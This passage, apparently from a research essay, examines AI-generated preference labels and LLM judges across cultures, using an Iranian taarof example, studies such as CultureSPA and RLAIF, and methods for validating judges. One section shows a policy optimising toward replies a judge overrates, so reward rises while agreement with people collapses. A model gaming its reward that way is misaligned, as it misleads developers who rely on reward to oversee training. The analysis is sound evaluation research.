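The method still relied heavily on people. The researchers wrote the principles and the worked examples in the prompts, and crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Human raters also supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, which the researchers mixed with the model's 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness. Crowdworkers who tested the finished chatbots found the one trained with AI feedback more harmless than one trained on human labels. But the researchers had told them to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones.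 The people who labelled the older training data had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion, so the comparison favours AI feedback.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one copy of a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on a larger version's choices between pairs of answers, and another copy on human choices from the same datasets. Evaluators had no clear preference between the two models on summaries of Reddit posts or helpful conversation, with the model trained on AI labels winning 50% and 52% of comparisons respectively. On a separate test of harmlessness, they rated 88% of that model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels.

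The AI labels matched human choices on at most 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. For summaries they matched 78%, slightly above the 73% to 77% rate at which people agree with each other. However, the 78% comes only from pairs where the human rater was highly confident, which are probably easier. Training can still work when the labels contain many scattered errors, but not when they are consistently wrong about a custom.

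Neither study compared raters from different societies. Under one of Bai and colleagues' principles, the feedback model picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give, so the model has to decide whether it is polite to accept the free taxi ride. Lambert describes how developers have since extended AI feedback from preference labels to rubric-based rewards. If a rubric lists politeness as a criterion, the model still has to decide what counts as polite.

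Both studies also used the model's probabilities as labels. A label of 0.6 trains a reward model as if 60% of raters had chosen that answer, but the number is the model's confidence, not the share of people who prefer the answer. When Bai and colleagues had the feedback model reason before choosing, nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. They got better results by limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6. The largest reward difference a label can train toward is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even if everyone in a society would make the same choice.

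### Four sources of cultural information

A synthetic label can draw on four kinds of human input. Each leaves something for the model to fill in.

| Source | What people supplied | What the model must fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Text from initial training | Whatever they happened to write | Customs that people rarely describe |
| Written rules | Principles or criteria | What general words mean in a particular society |
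| Survey averages | Answers to questionnaires | How an attitude affects the choice between two answers |
| A few human labels | Judgements on a small sample | Preferences on questions unlike those in the sample |

### Drawing on what a model has read

Xu, Leng and colleagues developed CultureSPA to draw on a model's existing knowledge of different countries. They began with 260 questions from the World Values Survey, without people's answers. Using these as examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B wrote about 13,000 new multiple-choice questions on the same topics. It then answered each question once with no country in the prompt and once as a person from each of 18 countries. The researchers kept an answer only if naming the country had changed it. They fine-tuned the model on the 62,127 examples that remained, about 27% of the answers given for a named country.

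Suppose one of the questions is about the taxi ride. If the model's default answer is to accept the free ride, but its answer as an Iranian is to insist on paying, the second answer goes into the training data. If it answers "accept" both times because it never learned about taarof, the question is left out of the Iranian data. If it wrongly changes its answer for some other country, the wrong answer goes into the training data, because nobody compares the changed answers with people's.

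The selection rule seems to help. Training on changed answers gave the best results, especially for countries the original model had represented poorly. When Xu and colleagues trained on unchanged answers instead, the model's fit improved for a few countries, such as Canada and Britain, but became much worse for Asian and African ones.

The overall gain was small. Xu and colleagues scored the model's fit to each country as

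score = 100 × (1 − √(Σ(aᵢ − rᵢ)²) / D),

where aᵢ is the most common answer to question i in that country, rᵢ is the model's answer and D is the largest possible distance. Simply telling the original model which country to represent gave an average score of 66.22, and CultureSPA raised this to 67.29. The distance from people's answers therefore shrank by about 3%. Four times as much synthetic data raised the score only to 67.53. A more elaborate prompt brought it to 69.11, but that prompt included real survey answers from the country. The score also ignores disagreement within a country, because it uses only the most common answer.

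### Writing the rules down

Rules can direct a model more precisely than a country's name can. *BridgeAlign* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used rules to create more than 210,000 synthetic preference pairs for the humanities and social sciences. Its authors include researchers from Alibaba's Qwen group, so the work gives some idea of what people at a large developer are trying.

For each pair, a model read a document from the web, wrote an instruction that could have produced it, and then wrote its own document from that instruction. It scored both documents for readability, applicability and "human touch", using experts' criteria. In one version of the method, the higher-scoring document became the preferred one. In another, the model rewrote the better document to have less emotion, depth and creativity, which made the two documents in each pair harder to tell apart.

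To check the scoring, 20 people rated more than 400 documents. Scores from the model that generated the data agreed with the majority rating 86% of the time, and GPT-4.1's agreed 91% of the time. But a model wrote all of these documents, whereas the labels often depended on comparing a model's document with one from the web. Peng and colleagues note that models tend to overrate their own writing, and this check could not detect that bias.

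A developer could write cultural rules in the same way. GPT-4 marked answers about taarof accurately when its prompt stated what the custom required. But a usable rule has to cover the exceptions, such as when a chief executive should accept an employee's tea. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their 16 principles contain very little information, and they found that using more principles did not significantly affect how harmless the rewritten answers were. Short, general principles seem mainly to help a model select which of its existing knowledge to apply.

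### Starting from survey averages

Surveys can supply information that a model never learned from text. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra, 2026) describes CultureLLM, a 2024 method that fine-tunes a model for a particular culture using World Values Survey data and reworded versions of it. For example, if most respondents in a country said that strangers can't be trusted, the developer would train the model to give this answer to the survey's question and to a hundred rewordings of it. The model would learn to respond consistently however someone phrased the question, but all these examples would rest on one survey result.

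Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues tested how useful a much smaller amount of survey information could be. They took 16 countries' average scores from the Global Preferences Survey for six traits: trust, risk-taking, patience, altruism, willingness to return favours, and willingness to punish unfairness. They kept only the sign of each score, positive or negative.

Language models generated 658 scenarios, each with two responses, one meant to express more of a trait and the other less. In the trust scenarios, the researchers marked the more trusting response as preferred if a country's trust score was zero or higher, and the less trusting one if it was negative. They then used DPO to train an adapter (a small set of extra parameters) on top of Llama 3.1 8B for each country.

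This procedure makes countries look more different or more alike than they are. The United States has no negative scores and Mexico has only negative ones, so their labels are opposite on all 658 pairs. Russia has the same signs as Mexico, so its labels are identical to Mexico's.

The researchers tested the adapters on 23 World Values Survey questions without naming the country. On the trust questions, the seven countries with scores of zero or higher all ranked above the nine with negative scores. The rank correlation between the adapters' answers and the original trust scores was 0.74.

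This is the correlation one would expect if the adapters had learned the signs and nothing else. If the two groups separate perfectly but the order within each group is random, the expected rank correlation is

(7/16 × 9/16 × 8²) / ((16² − 1)/12) = 15.75 / 21.25 ≈ 0.74.

The numerator is the variance in rank from the gap between the groups, whose average ranks differ by 8. The denominator is the total variance of 16 ranks. The labels contained no information about the size of each country's score, and the correlation is no evidence that the adapters recovered any.

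The adapters' correlation with people's answers to the trust questions was only 0.32, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.77. Sixteen countries are too few to establish whether there is any relationship. People's answers in one survey also correlated at only 0.39 with the trust scores in the other, again with an interval that includes zero, so the two surveys may measure different things.

To match the distribution of people's answers, an adapter would have had to move 49% of its probability to other options, on average across the 23 questions. The original model, prompted with the country's name, would have had to move 37%. This comparison is rough because the researchers couldn't confirm that all the runs used identical model versions and scoring. Still, the model that followed the trust scores best was not the one that most resembled people. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues conclude that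 keeping a survey anchor and resembling a population are separate, and neither guarantees the other.

### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

A developer can also ask people to label a small sample and use their labels to correct a much larger set of AI labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent work that gives mathematical guarantees for recovering human preferences from this mix of labels.

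Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 depend on taarof, and always prefers accepting the free ride on those 1,000. Iranian raters then label 50 of the taarof pairs and prefer insisting on paying in 40 of them. The developer can estimate that Iranians prefer insisting about 80% of the time, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and correct the remaining taarof labels to match. But if the raters label 50 pairs drawn at random from all 10,000, only about five will involve taarof, and the developer could easily mistake those few disagreements for noise. Someone has to suspect where the judge goes wrong before the developer can choose the right pairs for people to label.

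Mixing human and AI labels doesn't always help. Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that it brought no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work.

### Must human judgement come first?

The argument that it must rests on a limit to what any computation can do with its inputs. Let C be a population's preferences, D everything people have supplied about them (text, rules, surveys and labels), and Y the synthetic labels. If Y depends on C only through D, a result called the data-processing inequality gives

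I(C; Y) ≤ I(C; D),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A model can reword, combine and multiply what people supplied, but its labels can't contain more information about a population than its inputs did. Mexicans and Russians surely differ in many of their preferences, but a developer who trains on identical labels for both can't teach a model what those differences are.

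The inequality doesn't imply that people must label preference pairs, because D already includes a huge amount of text. Models learned American norms well enough to predict average ratings better than nearly any individual American could. This argument is strongest for customs that people often describe and weakest for those that locals take for granted.

The inequality also doesn't measure how much of the available information a model uses. If a model has information that it doesn't use in its answers, synthetic labels can improve those answers without adding any information. Lee, Phatale and colleagues showed this using the same PaLM 2 model as judge and policy. The model rated its own answers from 1 to 10 and was trained on the ratings. People preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 66% of comparisons on helpful conversation, so the model was evidently better at recognising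 helpful answers than at producing them by default.

For culture, the evidence that a model can improve itself in this way is weaker. The gain from translating the taarof scenarios into Persian suggests that unused knowledge can matter a great deal for a particular custom. But CultureSPA produced only a small gain, and more synthetic data added little. Llama 3 8B may have had little more unused knowledge, or the method may have failed to elicit it. A larger model might gain more.

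A third reply is that people can supply the information more cheaply than by labelling pairs. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Once survey researchers have published a country's six scores, a developer can label all 658 pairs for that country automatically. But the labels assume that survey scores predict which answers people prefer, for example that people in a country with low trust would prefer a chatbot's less trusting reply. Someone who distrusts strangers might still prefer an encouraging answer about how to meet the neighbours. Testing the assumption requires people to choose between answers, though a small sample may be enough.

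The information argument therefore supports only the claim that people have to supply the information at some point, not necessarily as new labels. For a well-documented custom, a written rule that a few locals have checked may be enough. But a developer would probably have to ask local readers about the connotation of jasmine in an Indonesian story, because people seldom explain it and values surveys are unlikely to cover it.

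### What a 98% agreement rate measured

High agreement with human checkers can make synthetic preferences look more representative than they are. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write scenarios in which people face a decision. Each option reflects one side of a conflict, such as taking versus avoiding risk or competing versus collaborating. Annotators checked 200 scenarios and confirmed more than 98% of the labels. Most annotators lived in the United States, and a few in China.

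The annotators judged whether an option expressed the preference named in its label. For example, if a scenario offered a secure job or a position at a new company, almost anyone would agree that the new company is the riskier choice. Their agreement doesn't show how many people in the United States, China or anywhere else would choose it. The annotators also saw each label before judging it, which makes agreement easier.

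The meaning of an option can depend on culture. Most Americans might label a passenger who accepts a free ride as friendly and one who insists on paying as distant, while Iranians might do the opposite. American annotators could agree almost perfectly with one another without revealing this difference.

Wang and colleagues built the dataset to study conflicts between individual preferences, not national ones, and they call for future work to include annotators from more cultures. The 98% figure is reasonable evidence for that purpose, but it would be misleading if a developer cited it to show that the preferences represent a population.

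### Simulated raters

Some researchers replace human raters with a language model. For *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had a language model play 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and score 2,000 answers. Ten AI judges scored the same answers for qualities such as truthfulness and clarity. The researchers then trained a small statistical model to predict the characters' scores from the judges' scores.

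The predictions explained about 58% of the variance in the scores. Sprejer and colleagues describe this as variance in human preferences, but no person gave any of the scores, so the result shows how well some AI scores predict others. Any mistakes that the characters and the judges shared would make the fit look better.

When the researchers used the average of all 14 characters as the target, the explained variance rose to about 70%. The judges were the same, but averaging removed much of the disagreement between characters, which made the target easier to predict. Explained variance also differed by character, from 44% for the child to 69% for the student.

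Simulated raters can also misrepresent real groups. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues cite earlier studies in which simulated survey respondents varied less than real people and models portrayed identity groups inaccurately. Ziems and colleagues warn that demographic personas can produce stereotypes or caricatures. In the test of personas for American groups, the judges exaggerated some differences between groups and invented others.

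Simulated raters who vary too little within a group can distort training even if they get the majority preference right. Suppose 60 of 100 real raters prefer answer A to answer B. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is then higher than B's by ln(60/40), or 0.41. A persona that nearly always gives the majority's answer might produce 98 labels for A and 2 for B, which raises the difference to ln(98/2), or 3.89. A reward model trained on those labels would overstate a moderate preference as a nearly unanimous one.

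### Who decides what the labels mean

When a model produces the labels, whoever writes its prompt or principles influences the result. Clients and project managers have similar influence over human labelling, but raters can interpret the same instruction differently, and their disagreements can appear in the data. A single AI judge applies its own interpretation to every pair.

Bai and colleagues argue that written principles can make these decisions more transparent, because people can read 16 principles if the developer publishes them, but can't read tens of thousands of human labels and summarise the values behind them. They also warn that automation may obscure how decisions are made. They chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and recommend that a larger group of stakeholders revise such principles and adapt them to the place where people will use the model.

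Public input on the principles wouldn't settle how a model should apply them. Ziems and colleagues ask how people with different values could agree on a constitution, how to ensure everyone interprets it the same way, and how to revise it as a society changes. If a developer asked representative groups in Iran and the United States to vote on principles, both might approve "be polite" by a wide margin, and the judge would then apply one idea of politeness to both countries.

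The developer would learn more by asking each group to apply the principle to a few dozen concrete cases, including the taxi ride. This would require new human preference labels, but far fewer than a reward model usually needs.

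## Checking a judge when people disagree for good reasons

A developer who has human verdicts on some concrete cases can also use them to estimate how far to trust the judge on the rest. In the usual check, several people rate each item in a sample, and the developer reduces their ratings to one "gold" label per item, typically by majority vote. The judge's score is the share of gold labels it matches. This works well for arithmetic, but raters may disagree about the reply to the taxi driver without any of them being wrong. The gold label then depends partly on how the developer asked the question.

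*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where more than one rating of an item is reasonable, so no single correct label exists. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, distinguishes two causes of this indeterminacy. A question can be ambiguous because it leaves out context, such as whether the taxi driver is an old friend of the passenger, or vague because it relies on a poorly defined concept, as "Which reply is more polite?" does. A developer can fix both problems by writing a better question, but people who understand a question the same way may still answer it differently.

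### Choosing one answer or marking every reasonable one

Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which a rater must select exactly one option. Raters can instead mark every option they consider reasonable, which gives a response set. Suppose the driver is an old friend. An Iranian rater might think the passenger could either insist on paying or accept the ride. Under forced choice, the rater has to pick one, and the other is not recorded.

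When raters must choose between two replies and split 50–50, they may all find both replies fine, or half may find only one reply acceptable and half only the other. In the first case, a reward model can safely score the replies equally. In the second, either reply will displease half of the users, and the developer needs to know which users each reply would displease.

Guerdan and colleagues describe how such data arise in an earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). Their model separates three sources of variation in ratings. People interpret an item differently, they make mistakes, and they have different ways of choosing when they find several options reasonable. For each item,

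O = F(Eθ*).

Here θ* is the share of raters who would endorse each response set if they worked carefully. The matrix E contains the probabilities that a rater marks a different set by mistake. The matrix F contains the probabilities that a rater picks each option from a given set, and O is the resulting share of forced choices for each option.

In an invented pool of 100 Iranian raters, 30 find only insisting reasonable, 30 find only accepting reasonable, and 40 find both reasonable. When everyone has to pick one, insisting wins 60 to 40 if three-quarters of those 40 choose it, but loses 40 to 60 if only a quarter do. The gold label is reversed even though everyone's opinion of what is reasonable is the same in both cases.

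Mistakes matter less in this example. Suppose four of the 40 raters overlook an option, so two mark only insisting and two mark only accepting. The response sets become 32, 32 and 36, and insisting wins by 59 to 41 instead of 60 to 40.

The developer can't tell from the forced choices alone which responses raters find reasonable. A result of 60 to 40 could also come from 60 raters who find only insisting reasonable and 40 who find only accepting reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when raters make no mistakes, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task has an option for each possible set. Adding "both are reasonable", and telling raters to use it whenever it applies, would be enough here.

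The model assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and choose from a response set in the same way, which is doubtful for raters from different societies. When in doubt, Iranians might pick the more formal reply and Americans the warmer one. Their forced choices would differ even if their response sets were identical, and a researcher could mistake an effect of the format for a difference in values. Collecting response sets from each group of raters avoids this problem.

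### A perfect score for the wrong judge

Suppose a developer wants to withhold any reply that at least half of Iranian raters could reasonably call rude, and tests two judges on 100 replies. Suppose also that raters who could call a reply either "rude" or "not rude" always choose "not rude" when they have to pick.

| Replies | What raters find reasonable | Majority under forced choice | Judge A | Judge B |
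|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 clearly fine | Only "not rude" | Not rude | Not rude | Not rude for 35, rude for 5 |
| 20 clearly rude | Only "rude" | Rude | Rude | Rude |
| 40 arguable | Both for 60% of raters, only "not rude" for 40% | Not rude | Not rude | Rude |

Judge A matches the majority label on all 100 replies and Judge B on only 55, so a developer using the usual check would choose Judge A. But 60% of raters could reasonably call the arguable replies rude, so the developer wants to withhold those 40 as well as the 20 clearly rude ones. Judge A makes the right decision on 60 replies and Judge B on 95.

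The result depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants to withhold only replies that most raters would definitely call rude should choose Judge A. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cutoff as a policy decision. They also prove that two measures of agreement can rank judges in opposite orders unless a higher score on one always means a higher score on the other. A developer therefore has to decide how to use the judge before choosing a measure.

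### The toxicity experiment

In the earlier version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues tested five judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people rated for toxicity. They scored each judge by how often its decision to allow or block a comment matched the decision implied by the human ratings.

The dataset contains only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume which answers raters would have marked as reasonable. They represented this assumption with a parameter β, the probability that someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. Choosing the judge by its agreement with the majority label always selected Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but whether that was a good choice depended on β.

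| Assumed β | Correct decisions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correct decisions, Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

At β = 0.3, the selected judge made the right decision on 55% of comments and the best judge on 84%. The 29-point gap is 34.5% of the best judge's score, which is where the first version's figure of 34% comes from. That figure depends on the assumed β, and at β = 0.4 the selected judge would do 58% worse than the best one. The published version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, reports that the usual method selects judges that perform up to 31% worse.

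The toxicity experiment shows that the usual method can fail, but not that it did on these comments. The method picked the best of the five judges when β was 0.2 or below. The researchers support a value of 0.3 or more by citing estimates of 0.32 and 0.44 from two of the judges. The estimates from the other three were between 0.04 and 0.11, and none of the five comes from people.

Mistral Small's scores also suggest that it wasn't a very discerning judge. If its decisions stayed the same at every β, its rise from 6% to 100% means that it blocked at least about 94% of the comments. It became the best judge when the assumptions implied that nearly every comment should be blocked. One of the measures based on response sets ranked Mistral Small best at β = 0, where it made the wrong decision 94% of the time. Collecting real response sets is therefore much safer than guessing them from forced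 choices.

Guerdan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true response sets. Raising the number of ratings per item from one to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested. One rating per item with a "both" option or its equivalent worked as well as three ratings without one. Forced choice affected the ranking of judges more than rater error did, because it can push people toward one option and a particular judge toward the other, whereas human mistakes affect the comparison for every judge.

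### Comparing the judge with one more rater

Even with a good measure of agreement, we still have to decide how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a benchmark that doesn't need gold labels. A judge is good enough if it represents the group at least as well as one of the group's own members does, after allowing for the judge's lower cost.

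The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. The researcher removes one rater and measures how well that rater and the judge each agree with the remaining raters on each item. This gives the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the removed rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the rater if its share is significantly greater than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of human labour. The researcher repeats this for every rater, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of the raters.

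Calderon and colleagues tried six language models with four ways of prompting on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. Putting examples in the prompt generally helped, while step-by-step reasoning and combining several models did not bring similar benefits.

Pooling raters from different cultures can make the result worthless for a minority. Suppose eight Americans and two Iranians rate replies to taxi drivers. All the Americans prefer accepting the free ride, as does the judge, and both Iranians prefer insisting on paying. If we remove one Iranian, the judge agrees with eight of the nine remaining raters, and the removed Iranian agrees with one. If we remove one American, the judge and the removed American each agree with seven of the nine. The judge beats the Iranians and ties with the Americans, which is enough to pass when ε is above zero. The judge would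 fail on every item if it were tested against three or more Iranians alone.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test that accounts for minority opinions in subjective tasks. If a developer knows which society each rater comes from, running the test separately for each society's raters is more direct.

A judge also passes this test more easily when people agree less. If raters answered at random, a judge that answered at random would represent the group as well as any rater, and with enough items it would pass. In the study of misbehaving AI described earlier, agreement among French raters was only a little above chance, so passing this test in France would mean very little. Developers should report raters' agreement with each other alongside the result.

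The original test requires the same raters to label every item, which is hard to arrange in many countries. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws several human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's rating, and tests whether agreement in the mixed panel is about as high as in an all-human panel. About 100 items were often enough. Language models passed in about half of the cases tested, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. The Community Alignment dataset would suit such a test because many people judged the same sets of answers.

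### Separating quality from the use of the scale

Agreement can be low because a judge has different preferences from people or because it uses the rating scale differently. These causes were hard to tell apart in the VOIR DIRE judges, which rarely gave low scores. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem with a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and the difficulty of exam questions together.

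In their version, each item has a hidden quality θ. The probability that a judge gives it a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ))).

The thresholds βₖ (unrelated to the β in the toxicity experiment) describe how much quality the judge requires for each score, and α describes how sharply the judge distinguishes quality. Two judges with α = 2 can place an item at the same quality, θ = 0, and still score it very differently. A lenient judge whose threshold for a 4 is −1 gives the item at least a 4 with a probability of 88%, while a strict judge whose threshold is 1 does so with a probability of 12%.

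Choi and colleagues first check whether a judge is consistent with itself. They add typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to the prompt and measure how much the judge's ratings shift. They also estimate how much of the variation in measured quality is real rather than uncertainty. None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on three of four criteria for summaries, but no judge was consistent enough when rating images. On a dialogue task, more detailed instructions made the judges more consistent but barely improved their ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

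The researchers compare the judge with people only after this check. They measure the distance between the distribution of quality estimates from the judge's scores and the distribution from human scores. This comparison doesn't match up individual items, so a judge that ranked every item in the opposite order to people could produce the same distribution and have a distance of zero. Item-level correlations would reveal this problem. In the study, they were 0.2 to 0.5 for text and close to zero for images.

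The model also assigns each item a single level of quality, which makes no sense for a dish that one group likes and another dislikes. A developer would have to estimate quality separately for each group.

### Comparing whole distributions

Another option is to compare the judge with the full spread of opinion on each item. Suppose 60% of Iranian raters prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. When asked repeatedly, Judge 1 always chooses A, while Judge 2 chooses A 45% of the time. A check against the majority label would pass Judge 1 and fail Judge 2, even though Judge 2 is closer to the raters' actual split.

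Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence for such comparisons. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Judge 1's divergence from the Iranian raters is 0.164, and Judge 2's is 0.011. If the judges' choices were used as preference labels, Judge 2's labels would lead to a slightly higher reward for B than for A, while Judge 1's would train the policy as though nobody preferred B. Which error is worse depends on how the judge is used, so both the majority result and the divergence are worth reporting.

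The comparison needs more raters than a majority vote does. With five raters per item, the observed share preferring A has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so the divergence for one item is mostly noise. Averaging over many items gives a usable estimate, but even a perfect judge would have a divergence above zero. Comparing one half of the human raters with the other half shows how much of the divergence comes from noise.

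### How many labels a check takes

To estimate an agreement rate p to within d, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent items. For an agreement rate near 75% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0025, or about 289 items. A separate check in each of ninety societies would take about 26,000. If five people rated each item, that would be about 130,000 human judgements. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would multiply all these numbers by four.

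A random sample of 289 items gives little information about culturally contested ones. In most of the safety datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined, only about 10% of the items were contested. At that rate, the sample would include about 29 contested items, and the margin of error for those would be about 16 percentage points.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A developer who can't afford enough human labels can combine the few they have with many from the judge. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, does this for averages, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that Iranians find acceptable.

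Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 replies. Iranian raters label a random 200 of them and accept 60%, while the judge accepts 78% of the same 200. The judge's rate is 18 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 80 − 18 = 62%. This estimate is correct on average even if the judge is bad, because the human labels measure the judge's error, but a better judge makes it more precise.

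A later refinement gives the judge's labels a weight λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

estimate = (human average on the sample) + λ × (judge's average on all replies − judge's average on the sample).

With unlimited judge labels and the best λ, the variance of the estimate is (1 − r²) times the variance with human labels alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The number of human labels needed to reach a given variance therefore falls by a fraction r².

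GPT-5's average correlation with survey results across societies was r = 0.27. A judge with that correlation would reduce the number of human labels a task needs by 7%, from 289 to 268. If the judge explained 89% of the variance, as GPT-4.5 did for American norms, the task would need 89% fewer labels, or 32.

These are ideal cases. Both figures come from comparisons with survey averages, which are easier to predict than one person's verdict. The 0.27 applies when researchers estimate how societies differ on a given scenario, and the 89% applies when they estimate an average over scenarios within the United States. The method saves least where models are worst at predicting how societies differ.

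The method also doesn't automatically reduce the number of labels needed to measure the judge's agreement with people. To use fewer, the developer needs something that predicts where the judge will be wrong, such as its confidence. If the judge is equally confident in its right and wrong verdicts, the developer still needs all 289 labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects for two kinds of error separately. In the simplest form, a judge accepts a share t of the replies that people find acceptable and a share f of those they don't. If it accepts a share q of all replies, the true share of acceptable ones is (q − f)/(t − f). With t = 0.9, f = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the true share is 75%. But if the judge wrongly accepts more replies about Iran, so that f is 0.7 for them, their true share is 50% with t and q unchanged. The paper includes a version with different error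 rates for different groups of outputs, which would suit a judge used in several societies. People in each society would still have to label enough replies to estimate the rates.

### A limit on what the judge can save

Correction works best when the judge is much more accurate than the model it evaluates, but developers of the strongest models may not have such a judge. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier: LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the Data*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no correction method can cut the required number of human labels by more than half.

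A calculation for yes-or-no labels shows where the limit comes from. Suppose people find a share b of a chatbot's replies acceptable, with b above one half, and the judge's verdict on a reply is also right with probability b. The judge is most informative if all its mistakes are of one kind, namely rejecting acceptable replies. In that case,

r² = 1 − 1/(2b).

Since b can't exceed 1, r² can't exceed one half. If 75% of replies are acceptable and the judge is right 75% of the time, it can save at most one third of the labels, reducing 289 to 193. Most judges also accept some bad replies, so they save less. Dorner and colleagues found that savings in practice were smaller than their theoretical limit.

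The result assumes that each reply has a correct label and that the judge is no better at recognising good replies than the model is at producing them. The second assumption can fail, since judging may be easier than writing. But a judge and a model that learned from similar text may lack the same local knowledge, which makes the assumption plausible for replies that depend on that knowledge. The first assumption fails when raters disagree for good reasons, unless the developer redefines the correct label, for instance as the share of a specified group of raters who accept the reply.

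The limit applies to estimating a model's overall score. It doesn't determine how many human labels a developer needs to train a model, where many noisy labels can be useful if their errors are scattered.

### Why one check is not enough

A check before training tests the judge on the answers the policy gives at that time. Training then shifts the policy towards answers the judge overrates.

Suppose 10% of a policy's replies to Iranian taxi drivers accept the ride with effusive thanks. The judge approves of these replies, but Iranian raters don't. The judge agrees with the raters on 95% of the other replies. Its overall agreement is therefore 85.5%, and it passes the check.

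Let the reward be 1 for an effusive reply and 0 for any other. As in the earlier DPO example, β controls how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and this penalty, it multiplies the odds of an effusive reply by e^(1/β).

| Stage | Effusive replies | Judge's agreement with Iranian raters |
|---|---|---|
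| Before training | 10% | 85.5% |
| After training with β = 0.5 | 45% | 52% |
| After training with β = 0.25 | 86% | 13% |

The judge hasn't changed, but its agreement with people collapsed because the policy now mostly gives the replies that the judge gets wrong. Meanwhile, the average reward rose from 0.10 to 0.86, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going very well. Labelling more of the original answers wouldn't help either, so people have to rate answers from the current policy.

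A developer may also change the judge itself by editing its prompt or replacing the underlying model. Choi and colleagues argue that a substantially reworded prompt is a new measuring instrument that needs its own consistency check.

Norms change more slowly, but a judge trained on older text may still fall behind. Most of the models Eriksson and colleagues tested could not reliably identify which way norms had shifted. An old set of human labels may also be out of date, so a judge that matches it perfectly may not reflect current norms.

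### A protocol for two societies

Suppose a developer wants to use one judge for a chatbot's users in Iran and the United States. The developer should first define each reference pool precisely. "Iranians" is too broad, but "Persian-speaking adults living in Iran, recruited in five provinces, with quotas for age and sex" is specific enough for others to know whose judgement the judge is supposed to reproduce. Before seeing any results, the developer should also decide what the judge is for and how well it must perform in each pool.

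The next step is to collect two samples of answers from the policy that the developer plans to train. One is a random sample of 289 pairs, which shows how the judge would do in ordinary use. The other contains 289 contested pairs, on which the two countries' pools of raters disagree. To find these, people from both countries suggest situations where customs might differ, and a few raters from each pool label candidate pairs. Models shouldn't choose the contested pairs alone, because they would miss customs they haven't learned. Different people should then rate the selected pairs for the check itself, since some of the first-round disagreement will have been due to chance.

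Five raters from each pool mark every reply they find reasonable and say which one they prefer, if either. Two pools give 5,780 ratings. The judge rates the same pairs several times, with the order of the replies swapped and small changes to the prompt. If its verdicts often change, the developer has to fix that before comparing them with people's preferences.

The developer then reports the results separately for each pool and each sample. These results should include agreement with the majority, the share of verdicts that fall within what most raters find reasonable, the distance from the full distribution, the alternative annotator test, and agreement among the raters. An average across the two pools should not decide whether the judge passes. If it passes for Americans and fails for Iranians, the developer can use it for American conversations and have people label the Iranian ones. *Challenges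 and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* mentions a study that used objective measures instead of an LLM judge because LLM judges were unreliable in low-resource languages.

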